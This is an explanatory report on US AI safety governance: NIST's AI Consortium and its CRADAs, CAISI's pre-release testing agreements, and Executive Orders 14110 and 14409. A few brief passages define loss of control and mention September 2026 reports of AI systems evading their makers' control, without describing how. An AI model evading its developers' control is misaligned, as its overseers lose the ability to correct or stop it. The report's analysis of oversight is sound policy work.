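# Voluntary and Binding AI Safety Arrangements in the United States

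## What makes an AI safety arrangement voluntary or binding

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety arrangements in the United States are the laws, government orders, contracts and public promises that govern how companies test, secure and release their most capable AI systems. Most are voluntary, meaning that no law requires a company to join. The voluntary arrangements include a research consortium under a federal standards agency, government testing of new models before release, and an accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026. A binding rule is a duty that a statute or regulation imposes whether or not a company agrees, enforced by a penalty or court order. AI developers' binding duties come from a few state laws and from general federal law, such as the ban on deceptive business practices.

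The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the federal approach as relying largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, partnerships with industry, and agencies' existing powers. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press gives the car industry as an example of a different approach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, shares the data with the public, and sets national safety standards. No federal agency sets such standards for general-purpose AI models.

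### Frontier models and their risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Because AI models keep improving, each law or order that uses the idea sets its own threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking ability. California's frontier law sets its threshold by the amount of computing used to train a model, so a model can be covered by the order but not the law, or the reverse.

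The main risks at issue are cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. A model good at finding software flaws can help a defender repair them or an intruder exploit them. A model with enough knowledge of biology or chemistry could help someone without specialist training make a weapon. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it, in ways they cannot readily stop.

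Few arrangements cover all of these equally. The order's threshold depends on cyber capability alone, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen would not meet it. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal policy has shifted since 2023 from AI safety, meaning the alignment of systems with human values, towards security against outside threats. Loss of control regained attention in September 2026. Burke reports that President Donald Trump asked the leading companies that month for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control.

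### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

A state law and a White House pledge look very different on paper, but the same five questions apply to both:

1. Who must take part?
2. What do they owe?
3. Who checks?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Who can end it?

In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argue that AI policy needs enforceable obligations, made up of rules for conduct, mechanisms to secure compliance and remedies for violations. Even with all three, an arrangement achieves little if the riskiest developer can stay out of it or if one official can cancel it.

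The answers depend heavily on the type of legal instrument.

| Instrument | Who must take part | What they owe | Who checks | What follows a breach | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone the text covers, willing or not | The duties in the text | The agency or attorney general that the legislature names | Fines, court orders, sometimes prosecution | The legislature; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |
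| Agency regulation | Everyone within the rule | More detailed duties, within limits that a statute sets | The agency that wrote the rule | The penalties that the statute allows | The agency, by a new rulemaking; the legislature; a court |
| Executive order | Officials of the executive branch | Whatever the president directs | The White House and agency heads | Discipline or dismissal; seldom anything an outsider can take to court | The current president or any later one |
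| Contract with an agency | Only those who sign | The terms they signed | Each party watches the other | Termination, or a claim for breach | The parties, on the terms of the contract |
| Public pledge | Only those who choose to | What they promised, often in general words | Nobody, unless the pledge names someone | Bad publicity; legal trouble if the promise misled people | Each company, for itself |

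A legislature can pass a statute that gives an agency power to fill in the details by writing regulations. The agency normally publishes a draft and takes public comments before it issues the final regulations. A court can strike down a regulation that goes beyond the power the legislature gave. An agency that wanted to license AI models would first need a statute that allowed it to.

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a directive from the president that requires executive-branch officials to take or stop some action. An order can direct officials' work on AI companies without requiring anything of the companies themselves. For example, Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for testing frontier models but left developers free to decline the tests. An order is also easy to undo. Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's main AI order on 20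 January 2025, the day he took office.

A pledge is the least binding of the five. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "nonbinding". The companies that signed it have since agreed to deadlines for four of its central goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of December 2026. No statute sets a penalty for missing that deadline.

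The third question, who checks, is often the hardest to answer well. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* said that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. An external auditor that the company picks and pays is at best a partial check. Sometimes outsiders cannot even find out what participants are supposed to do. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it to the public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

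### Why "voluntary" does not mean "unenforceable"

An arrangement is voluntary if a company can choose whether to join it, and enforceable if the company can face consequences for breaking it. An arrangement can be both, as with a loan, since nobody has to take one out but a lender can sue a borrower who stops paying.

No law requires a company to join the NIST AI Consortium, a research group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But members generally sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the person who signs must have the authority to "legally bind" the organisation. Unlike companies that haven't signed, members may describe the consortium publicly only in wording set by the contract, and NIST promises "appropriate action" against any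 that go further.

Officials must follow a lawful executive order, but most orders end with a clause, such as section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409, that gives outside parties no right to enforce the order in court. If an agency misses a deadline in such an order, a citizen or company therefore cannot sue under it.

A voluntary pledge can have legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises a safety promise and then ignores it may face enforcement by the commission. A binding rule can be weak in practice if the legislature gives no agency the staff or technical skill to find violations.

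### NIST, its consortium and CAISI

A non-regulatory agency is a government body that has no power to write rules for private companies or to punish those that disobey. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, describes itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency" whose mission is to promote innovation and competitiveness through measurement, standards and technology. The engineers' association IEEE's reference page, *NIST*, also says that the agency does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards.

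Companies follow NIST's guidelines because they find them useful, or because customers and insurers expect them to. A guideline becomes a duty only when someone with separate authority makes it binding, as a legislature can in a statute or a buyer can in a contract.

Three names recur in discussions of federal AI safety work:

- NIST itself carries out AI research, develops methods of testing and evaluation, and writes guidelines and voluntary standards.
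- The NIST AI Consortium brings together organisations that contribute expertise, data, products or models to joint research on how to measure AI.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a centre within NIST, signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests for capabilities that may put national security at risk.

Membership of the consortium does not mean that the government has tested a company's models. The wording NIST prescribes for members includes a statement that it does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. CAISI tests models under separate agreements with individual developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed early ones, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. On its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation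 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control, as examples of the "demonstrable risks" on which it concentrates.

CAISI also shows why it matters who can end an arrangement. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a statute, the administration can reshape the centre on its own, and it has done so more than once. In 2025 the Commerce Department changed the centre's name from the US AI Safety Institute and adjusted its priorities, as SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy, reported at the time. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that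 three of the centre's senior officials would now answer to White House officials.

### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The law firm Wiley summarises the order in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

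In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The federal term is far broader because it adopts the statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, and so would include a spam filter. The order changed no company's duties, but Trump also told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a new statutory definition for Congress to consider. Lawyers at Wiley say complications could arise if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and company compliance programmes.

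The order's reception shows the limits of a presidential order. Federal agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found "AI" in half of the 12 science projects that the Energy Department listed in an announcement about Super Intelligence. A presidential order of this kind does not bind California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who directed his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted that Congress would not adopt the new term either.

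CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The following sections keep the older names, AI and CAISI, except in titles and quotations.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies, among them Google and OpenAI, give the Biden White House a set of voluntary safety commitments.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
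- 2 November 2023: NIST announces the AI Safety Institute Consortium in the Federal Register.
- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110. Three days later he signs Executive Order 14179 on American leadership in AI.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
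- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 29 May 2026: NIST renames its consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invites new members.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the renaming order, and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
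- 3 December 2026: The White House task force on AI and the six companies set the first deadlines under the Accord.

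## How the NIST AI Consortium works

The NIST AI Consortium is a research partnership in which companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies work with NIST on ways to measure what AI systems can do and how they fail. NIST's October 2026 member list has about 190 names, including leading developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and research groups that test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research. The tractor maker Deere and the New York Public Library are also members. NIST founded the partnership in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). In 2026 it changed the name, the mission and the contract that members sign.

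### How an organisation joins

To join, an organisation first sends NIST a letter of interest describing the role it wants to play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST estimates that the paperwork takes about five minutes. NIST does not treat anything in the letter as proprietary, so applicants should leave out trade secrets.

Organisations with relevant expertise, products, data or models can apply, including those based abroad, but individuals cannot. NIST screens applicants before offering them a contract, and accepts those with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. There is no closing date, and NIST expects to review new letters about twice a year.

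According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, organisations had 75 days to apply in the first intake, which closed on 15 January 2024. More than 600 sent letters of interest, and the consortium had more than 200 members by 8 February. NIST continued to admit organisations that had already applied but accepted no new letters.

A successful applicant signs a CRADA, or a separate contract if the law does not allow it to sign a CRADA. The agreement must name everyone who will take part on the organisation's behalf, including people who help only briefly and people who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or another member. If a company wants to add an engineer later, NIST must first sign and return an amendment that names the engineer.

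In February 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that members had to pay $1,000 a year. NIST's current application page and FAQ mention no fee, although the contract could still include one. Membership also requires staff time, because NIST expects members to contribute technical expertise. Other contributions it wants include models, data, products, infrastructure and meeting space.

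Applicants state their organisation's main area of expertise and proposed project team on the application form. Neither the form nor the FAQ explains how NIST assigns members to task groups. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of that year's official notice, NIST alone will decide who joins separate groups for national-security research, and those groups will have extra security requirements.

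### What a CRADA commits each side to

Congress created the CRADA in 1986 to help move technology from federal laboratories to industry. The rules are in Title 15, section 3710a of the U.S. Code. They apply to federal laboratories of every kind, and Congress did not write them with AI safety in mind.

Under a CRADA, the government can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property and other resources to a specified research project, but it cannot give money to a non-federal partner. The partner can contribute the same kinds of resources, as well as money, which the laboratory may use to hire people for the project. A university that joins the consortium therefore gets no grant under the agreement, and a small non-profit has to pay for staff time from its own budget.

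The statute also requires laboratories, when choosing partners, to give special consideration to small businesses and consortia that include them, and to prefer businesses in the United States that agree to manufacture any resulting products substantially there. For a company under foreign control, the laboratory considers, where appropriate, whether the foreign country's government lets American organisations make similar agreements.

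A company is unlikely to share unpublished test results with an agency if competitors or journalists can then request copies. The statute forbids the government to disclose trade secrets, or confidential commercial or financial information, that it obtains from a partner. If the joint research produces information that would have been confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory can protect it for up to five years, including from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can authorise up to 30 years for technology, such as nuclear technology, that may take unusually long to reach the market.

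Rights in an invention depend on who made it. If a company's engineer, working alone under the agreement, invents a way to detect whether an AI model is hiding an ability, the company can keep the patent. In exchange, the government normally gets a free, permanent, non-exclusive licence to use the method for its own purposes.

If a NIST scientist makes the invention, alone or with the engineer, NIST can license or transfer the patent to the company. It must give the company the option of an exclusive licence in a field of use they agreed beforehand. If there are several partners, as in a consortium, NIST must offer them options that together amount to the same rights. The government again keeps a free licence.

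In exceptional circumstances, the government can make a company with exclusive rights to such an invention license it to someone else. It can do this, for example, if the company is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need or has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States. This power concerns only the use of patents, so it gives NIST no say in how a company tests or releases an AI model.

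How a partner leaves depends on its agreement, since the statute has no rule on this. NIST provides the consortium's template agreement to qualifying applicants. No law requires membership, so a company that left under the terms of its contract would face no penalty. However, the government's licences are irrevocable and would continue after the company left.

### From AISIC to the NIST AI Consortium

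NIST announced AISIC three days after President Biden signed his executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) describes the project as serving the order's priorities. It also links the work to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing AI risks.

The notice set nine tasks. They included developing benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, tools for authenticating digital content, and guidance on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Others concerned the skills of AI workers and how people make sense of AI.

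NIST began to change the consortium's direction more than a year before renaming it. In early March 2025, NIST sent members a revised CRADA. According to the trade news site Biometric Update, NIST used the revision to tell its partners to stop naming AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among their aims.

On 29 May 2026 NIST (2026) published the notice that renamed the consortium. The notice cites an executive order Trump signed in January 2025 and his AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST kept most of the original mission statement, which is about finding "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics" for AI, but changed the purpose of those techniques. It changed the wording again after Trump ordered agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence".

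| Date | What the techniques and metrics should promote |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", especially the most advanced systems |
| May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

The new mission also includes economic aims. NIST's announcement lists investment in AI-enabled science and promotion of American AI technology, alongside work on an "AI evaluation ecosystem".

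NIST also shortened its list of desired fields of expertise from 17 to 11. It removed AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, which study technology together with the people who use it. It added security vulnerabilities. Governance, explainability and testing methods stayed on the list.

In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent" and would provide a hub for interested parties. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) repeated the promise. The current application page still mentions the hub but omits the words "open and transparent". NIST now gives members the complete list of the consortium's activities, goals and outcomes.

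Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their CRADAs. The May notice described the research as ongoing. In July, though, NIST said it expected the work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that little had been happening.

### The six task groups

NIST's plans for the renamed consortium show more continuity than the mission statement does. It announced six task groups:

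- **AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft:** develops tools for determining whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. The group's work feeds into early drafts of technical standards.
- **Annotation for AI Risks and Validity:** supports a toolkit for NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Annotation generally means labelling data, for example marking which of a chatbot's answers are harmful.
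- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods:** identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluating AI, and decides which matter most.
- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL):** works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It looks for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence.
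- **AI Documentation Cards:** writes standard templates for describing datasets, models, AI systems and the tests that developers ran on them.
- **Chemical and Biological Security:** shares methods of measuring and evaluating AI that bear on chemical and biological security. NIST is restarting this group from AISIC.

AISIC worked on five areas: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. Evaluation is now more prominent, and several groups are devoted to it. No group has red-teaming or synthetic content as its main subject, although BENGAL covers some kinds of attack. No group's description mentions loss of control. The testing and evaluation groups could work on it, but NIST has not committed them to doing so.

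The list may grow. According to PolicyRisk, the May notice also names cybersecurity, high-security data centres, authenticating digital content and monitoring AI systems after release as areas for the consortium's work.

### How a zero draft becomes a standard

Private organisations write most technical standards in the United States. Experts from companies, universities and government agencies negotiate a text until they reach consensus, and anyone may then choose to follow it. IEEE, a consortium member, is one of these organisations.

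According to NIST, people who work on AI standards have repeatedly said that they need standards quickly because the technology changes so fast, but that they also need advice from many kinds of people who don't usually take part in standard-setting. Consulting more people tends to slow the process down.

NIST's answer is the zero draft, a detailed proposal that it prepares before the formal negotiations begin. The process has five steps:

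1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to choose and what to cover.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each topic it selects.
3. After comments on the outline, it publishes a full draft.
4. It revises the draft in further rounds of comment.
5. It submits the result to a standards developing organisation as a proposal for a new standard.

The organisation can then change the text or decline to take it up. Any standard it adopts is voluntary, like NIST's own guidelines.

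NIST began the pilot in March 2025 and chose two of four possible topics. The first is public documentation of AI datasets and models. NIST released a draft in July 2026 with templates that list what a developer should or could disclose. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI 2026) said NIST would take comments until 16 September and hold further rounds before submitting a final version.

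The second topic is testing, evaluation, verification and validation, for which NIST has published only an outline. The planned draft will be a general framework for setting requirements and organising tests, and will not focus on particular methods. Even if it became a standard, a developer would need other guidance to decide, for example, which questions to ask a model to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

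*AI Standards Zero Drafts*, by NIST's Jesse Dunietz, lists the consortium as one of four sources of advice on the zero drafts, along with emails, listening sessions and a working group on AI standards. NIST makes the final decisions on the text it submits.

### What the consortium has produced

During its first year, AISIC mainly supported NIST's work under Biden's executive order. In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024) describes the consortium's working groups as helping to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order. The order required NIST to produce guidance on subjects including generative AI, secure software and synthetic content. Some of NIST's deadlines were as late as 26 January 2025, six days after Trump rescinded the order.

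AISIC's members met in person for the first time in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. By then there were more than 290 of them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* highlights three pieces of work that members presented:

- findings on a voluntary template that organisations could use to report how they manage the risks of generative AI
- ways to improve tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology, covering what a model can do, who might misuse it and how to design the evaluation
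- an assessment of the difficulties in protecting models from deliberate misuse, with suggested next steps

These are useful subjects, but the announcement describes findings and plans more than finished tools. It gives no figures on how many organisations used the reporting template, and no example of a developer changing a model or safeguard because of the consortium's research.

FedScoop, which covers government technology, reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) that the consortium's activities had been unclear since its creation because NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. When NIST renamed the consortium, FedScoop called it the first news of the group in some time.

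The renamed consortium does not appear to have published any finished work since August 2026. The documentation draft is the closest thing to a public result, but NIST released it in July, before the consortium's work was due to resume. Four months is a short time for measurement research, so it is too early to judge from the lack of publications whether the new task groups will succeed.

### What NIST can and cannot enforce

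NIST's power over a consortium member comes from the contract. The restriction it has publicised most clearly is on public statements and appears in the 2026 amendment. The approved text has three sentences, which allow a member to say it is collaborating with NIST on measurement science, rule out any NIST endorsement of a product or service, and refer readers to the official notices.

Members may repost NIST's own announcements on social media. If a member wants to publish an opinion article, it must send the draft to NIST, whose public affairs office reviews and clears it. NIST promises to take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the approved wording, but its FAQ does not define the phrase. Ending the agreement would be an obvious option.

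The restriction makes it harder for a company to present its membership as government approval of its products. But a member that thought one company dominated its task group, or that the group had stopped doing useful work, also could not say so publicly without going beyond the approved text. Members can still publish their own research on AI safety, since the restriction applies to statements about the consortium.

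The consortium does not authorize NIST to require model testing, certify products as safe, block releases or impose fines. If a developer in the chemical and biological security group discovered that its new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the CRADA statute would not require the developer to tell NIST or delay the release. Any such duty would have to come from another law or contract.

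### Arguments for and against the design

The main argument for a consortium without regulatory powers is that companies may be more candid with it. A developer has little reason to voluntarily report a failed safety test to an agency that could fine it. NIST cannot impose fines, and the CRADA statute protects the developer's trade secrets. The argument is plausible, but there is too little public evidence to show whether developers have shared anything they would have kept from a regulator. They may also withhold information because their competitors are in the same consortium.

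The consortium also gives NIST access to expertise that it would struggle to pay for. In 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST was known to be underfunded, with about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion for all its work. Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led an AI ethics team at Twitter, told the site that the AI Safety Institute was an "unfunded mandate". Under a CRADA, companies and universities can lend staff, models and equipment to NIST without Congress having to appropriate money for them.

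Supporters also cited the pace of AI development. When NIST announced AISIC in 2023, it argued that a consortium could help the approach to safety evolve alongside AI.

NIST published statements from members at the launch. In hers, Elizabeth Barnes, the head of METR, welcomed the consortium as a step towards "empirical risk-mitigation".

A broad membership should make the consortium's methods more useful and harder for one company to shape. The members include developers, banks, hospitals, universities, civil-rights groups and organisations that study catastrophic risks from AI. However, the October 2026 list has about 100 fewer names than the total NIST gave in December 2024. NIST has not explained the difference. Some members may not have signed the 2026 amendment, or may have left for other reasons.

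The most obvious objection is that AI companies are helping to develop the methods that others will use to judge their products. The ban on federal funding probably makes this worse, because a large developer can easily assign several engineers to a task group, while a small non-profit often cannot. First-come, first-served admission does not correct this imbalance. The CRADA statute requires agencies to review their conflict-of-interest rules for employees, but that does not limit a company's influence in technical discussions.

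NIST can reduce this influence by inviting outsiders to check the work, as it does with zero drafts. It publishes the drafts and the comments on them, which anyone can submit. A company that wanted a weaker testing standard would have to get it past critics at NIST's public comment stage and then past the experts at a standards developing organisation.

The rest of the consortium's work is much less open, and confidentiality law explains only part of that. The CRADA statute protects trade secrets and confidential business information, but it does not require NIST to withhold agendas, task group membership lists or general summaries of findings, which NIST could publish without exposing members' secrets. The Federation of American Scientists, itself a member, has criticised the reliance on companies' own evaluations. A consortium that published little and evaluated no products would do little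 to reduce that reliance.

The consortium's dependence on the president's priorities is harder to fix. NIST tells applicants that activities may change with the priorities of NIST and the government. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" in AI had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, raising questions about how Republican priorities could shape NIST's study of powerful AI systems. The same concern could apply under a Democratic president, since AISIC's original tasks came largely from Biden's order.

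An elected government is entitled to set its research agencies' priorities, and better measurements of AI can serve both safety and economic growth. But frequent changes of direction make long projects hard to finish. The chemical and biological security group survived the change of administration, but NIST was only restarting it in May 2026, 17 months after members presented their work on the subject in Maryland.

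## Executive orders and government testing before release

A president can order federal officials to test AI models, but cannot order a company to provide one unless Congress has granted that power. Government testing before release therefore depends mostly on voluntary agreements with developers. Presidents Biden and Trump both promoted such testing through executive orders, and Biden's main order also imposed a binding requirement on companies.

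### What a president can order

An executive order must draw its authority from the Constitution or a statute. The Constitution puts the president in charge of the executive branch, so he can tell the Commerce Department what to study and which companies to approach, but he has no such general authority over private companies.

The Supreme Court set this limit on presidential power in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed the seizure.

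Congress has passed statutes giving presidents and agencies many specific powers over companies, and an executive order can use these powers. An order can bind an AI developer only as far as such a statute allows. Without one, it can only instruct officials. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, for example, consists of instructions to federal agencies, because a president cannot repeal a state's law.

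### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, included both binding and voluntary measures. Most of it instructed agencies. NIST, for example, had to write guidance on AI, which developers were free to ignore.

Companies had to comply with section 4.2 because it relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950 to let the president direct industry towards national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies about the industries on which defence depends. A court can impose a fine of up to $10,000 or a prison sentence of up to a year on anyone who wilfully refuses.

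Section 4.2 covered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a very capable general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping people make weapons. Until the Commerce Department chose another threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

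Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how they guarded them against theft
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

Owners of the largest computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

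A company had to report its test results but could release a model whatever the results were, even if red-teamers found that it could help design a pathogen. The White House announced in January 2024 that it was using the act to obtain reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but did not finish it before Biden left office.

Opponents argued that Congress had not intended a law about defence production to give the government oversight of general-purpose software. No court ruled on the argument before Trump rescinded the order.

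### What the revocation ended and what survived

Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. This removed the instruction to collect reports and left the proposed regulation without an order to support it, but the Defense Production Act remained in force.

Much of the voluntary work survived. NIST's finished guidance remained available, and because it had never been binding, it did not need an order. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had created inside NIST, also stayed open, and its agreements with developers were separate from the order.

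Three days after the rescission, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Projects that fit the new policy could continue, and the government kept testing models for national-security risks.

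The order also called for an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The AI Action Plan recommended that the institute, by then renamed CAISI, evaluate frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers. It also recommended that the government look for security flaws and foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries, and that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan imposed no testing requirement on developers.

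### CAISI's testing agreements

The institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements let it receive major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. They also did not cover other frontier developers.

CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what two parties intend to do and often creates no legally enforceable duty. The government technology publication MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

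The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate a model before release, assess it afterwards and carry out related research. Developers may also supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still have dangerous abilities, so testing it without safeguards gives a better idea of what it could do for someone who had stolen it or got past its refusals.

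The public sees only some of the results. In November and December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Under its new name, the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By November 2026, the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News. One director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, reportedly had to leave that spring after four days.

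When the government does not publish its findings, the public may hear about a test only from the developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards on the Fable 5 model and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may well be accurate, but readers cannot check the summary against the test, and a developer has more reason to repeat a favourable finding than an unfavourable one.

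### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

CAISI's agreements cover biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a second, narrower route. It puts security agencies in charge, gives NIST only a consulting role, and concerns only cyber capability. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the following process:

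1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests that measures how good an AI model is at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are covered frontier models. The director first consults other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
3. A developer that wants to know whether a model still in development is covered can ask the government.
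4. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date when it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

The fourth step protects the developer by making the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks.

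News coverage has often simplified the 30-day period. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) described it as "at least 30 days" before a model reaches the public. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer that offered a week would still be within its terms. The period also ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

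Section 3 does not specify what happens if tests show that a model is dangerous. If NSA testers found that a model could break into hospital networks unaided, the section would not give them the power to delay its release, and it would not require the developer to fix the model.

Under section 3(c) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the basis for a licensing system, but they keep the powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

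### The stricter draft that Trump dropped

Trump had planned to sign a tougher order on 21 May. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* compares the two versions:

| | Draft of May 2026 | Order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Review period | 90 days before release | Up to 30 days |
| Government's role | Formal authority to evaluate frontier models | Collaboration with developers |
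| Reporting by developers | Requirements closer to those in Biden's order | Softer terms |

Trump cancelled the ceremony over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". According to The Next Web, objections from AI companies were decisive. The companies argued that compulsory tests would slow them down while Chinese competitors faced no such requirement, and would set a precedent for the government to act as gatekeeper. Trump signed the final version in private.

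The draft would also have faced the legal problem that Truman did, because the administration would have needed a statute authorizing it to make companies submit their models for 90 days. The government's power to collect information under the Defense Production Act might have supported a reporting requirement, but it is much harder to see how it could have supported a mandatory wait before release.

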